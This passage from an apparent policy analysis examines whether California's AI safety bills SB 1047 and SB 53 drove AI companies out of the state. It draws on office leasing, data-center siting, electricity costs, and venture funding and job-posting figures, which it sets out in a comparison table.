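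Figures for the wider region make that last explanation less likely. AI companies have leased about 21 million square feet across San Francisco and Silicon Valley since 2019, according to CBRE research reported in World Property Journal. CBRE's *AI Boom Drives Office Leasing Surge in San Francisco Bay Area* (May 2026) ranked the two areas first in the country for growth in office demand from technology and AI companies. CBRE and JLL earn money from leasing offices, so they have an incentive to describe the market optimistically, but the leases are real transactions.

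### Where the models are trained

Training is the only part of AI development that mostly happens outside California, and this was already true before the bill. OpenAI trained GPT-4, which it released in March 2023, on Microsoft's computers in Iowa.

The largest newer sites are also in other states. OpenAI uses a campus in Abilene, Texas, the first site of Stargate, the data center project it announced with SoftBank and Oracle in January 2025. Amazon built a campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Meta chose Ohio and Louisiana, Microsoft chose Wisconsin and Georgia, and xAI chose Memphis. Google committed $40 billion to data centers in Texas in 2025, according to Stanford's 2026 index. Companies may use such data centers to serve customers as well as to train models.

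Electricity is the main reason. A campus that draws one gigawatt around the clock uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds about $88 million to its annual bill. Industrial customers in California pay on average more than twice the national price. If the gap were ten cents, the campus would cost $876 million a year more to run in California, about 146 times the $6 million cost of complying with SB 1047 in the earlier illustration. Large buyers negotiate their own prices, so the real gap could be smaller, but it would have to be far smaller before a safety law could affect the choice of location.

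Data center developers also need a lot of land and a quick connection to the grid, which are easier to find away from the coast. NVCA expects data center spending of more than $100 billion a year through 2028 and describes states as competing for it.

By contrast, San Francisco approved a 45-day moratorium on data centers in October 2026, and several other local governments in California were reviewing theirs (Sayre, 2026, *SF approves 45-day data center moratorium*). The moratorium will not by itself have moved any training run, because it is short and the city has little room for a gigawatt campus. But AI companies were filling the city's offices at the time, which shows how separate the locations of offices and data centers have become. Data centers face local opposition in many other states too.

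The data centers in Abilene and Memphis don't confirm Andreessen Horowitz's prediction that developers would build their products outside California. xAI announced its Memphis site in June 2024, and construction in Abilene began that month, before the legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would also probably still have applied to a San Francisco developer that used these sites.

California loses construction work and property tax, among other things, when data centers are built elsewhere. But the state collects income tax on researchers' high salaries and on the shares held by founders and early employees. Opponents who warned about lost capital gains revenue were referring to these people, who mostly stayed in the Bay Area.

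### The figures around the four dates

The table sets the series side by side. A dash means that no comparable figure exists for that period.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's share of US venture funding | – | 60% | Over 75%, to summer |
| Bay Area's share of US venture deals | – | 22%, to September | 21%, second quarter |
| California's share of US AI job postings | 15.7% | 17.2% | – |
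| New office leases by AI companies in San Francisco | Over 1 million sq ft, part of the year | 2.5 million sq ft | 2.4 million sq ft, to August |

None of these series fell as the relocation claim implies they would. California's share of job postings rose between the year of SB 1047 and the year of SB 53. Average monthly funding and leasing were both higher after SB 53 took effect than in 2025, though the funding figure depends heavily on a few laboratories that were already in San Francisco. These increases can't be credited to SB 53, because the AI boom is enough to explain them.

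The Bay Area's share of deals fell from 22 percent to about 21 percent, the only change in the direction opponents predicted. The share would have fallen by the same amount if SB 53 had caused one in twenty of the region's would-be start-ups to form in another state. But a change of one point is also normal from one quarter to the next, and the 2025 figure covers nine months while the 2026 figure covers three. The data rule out an exodus, but they are consistent with either a loss of one start-up in twenty or no loss.
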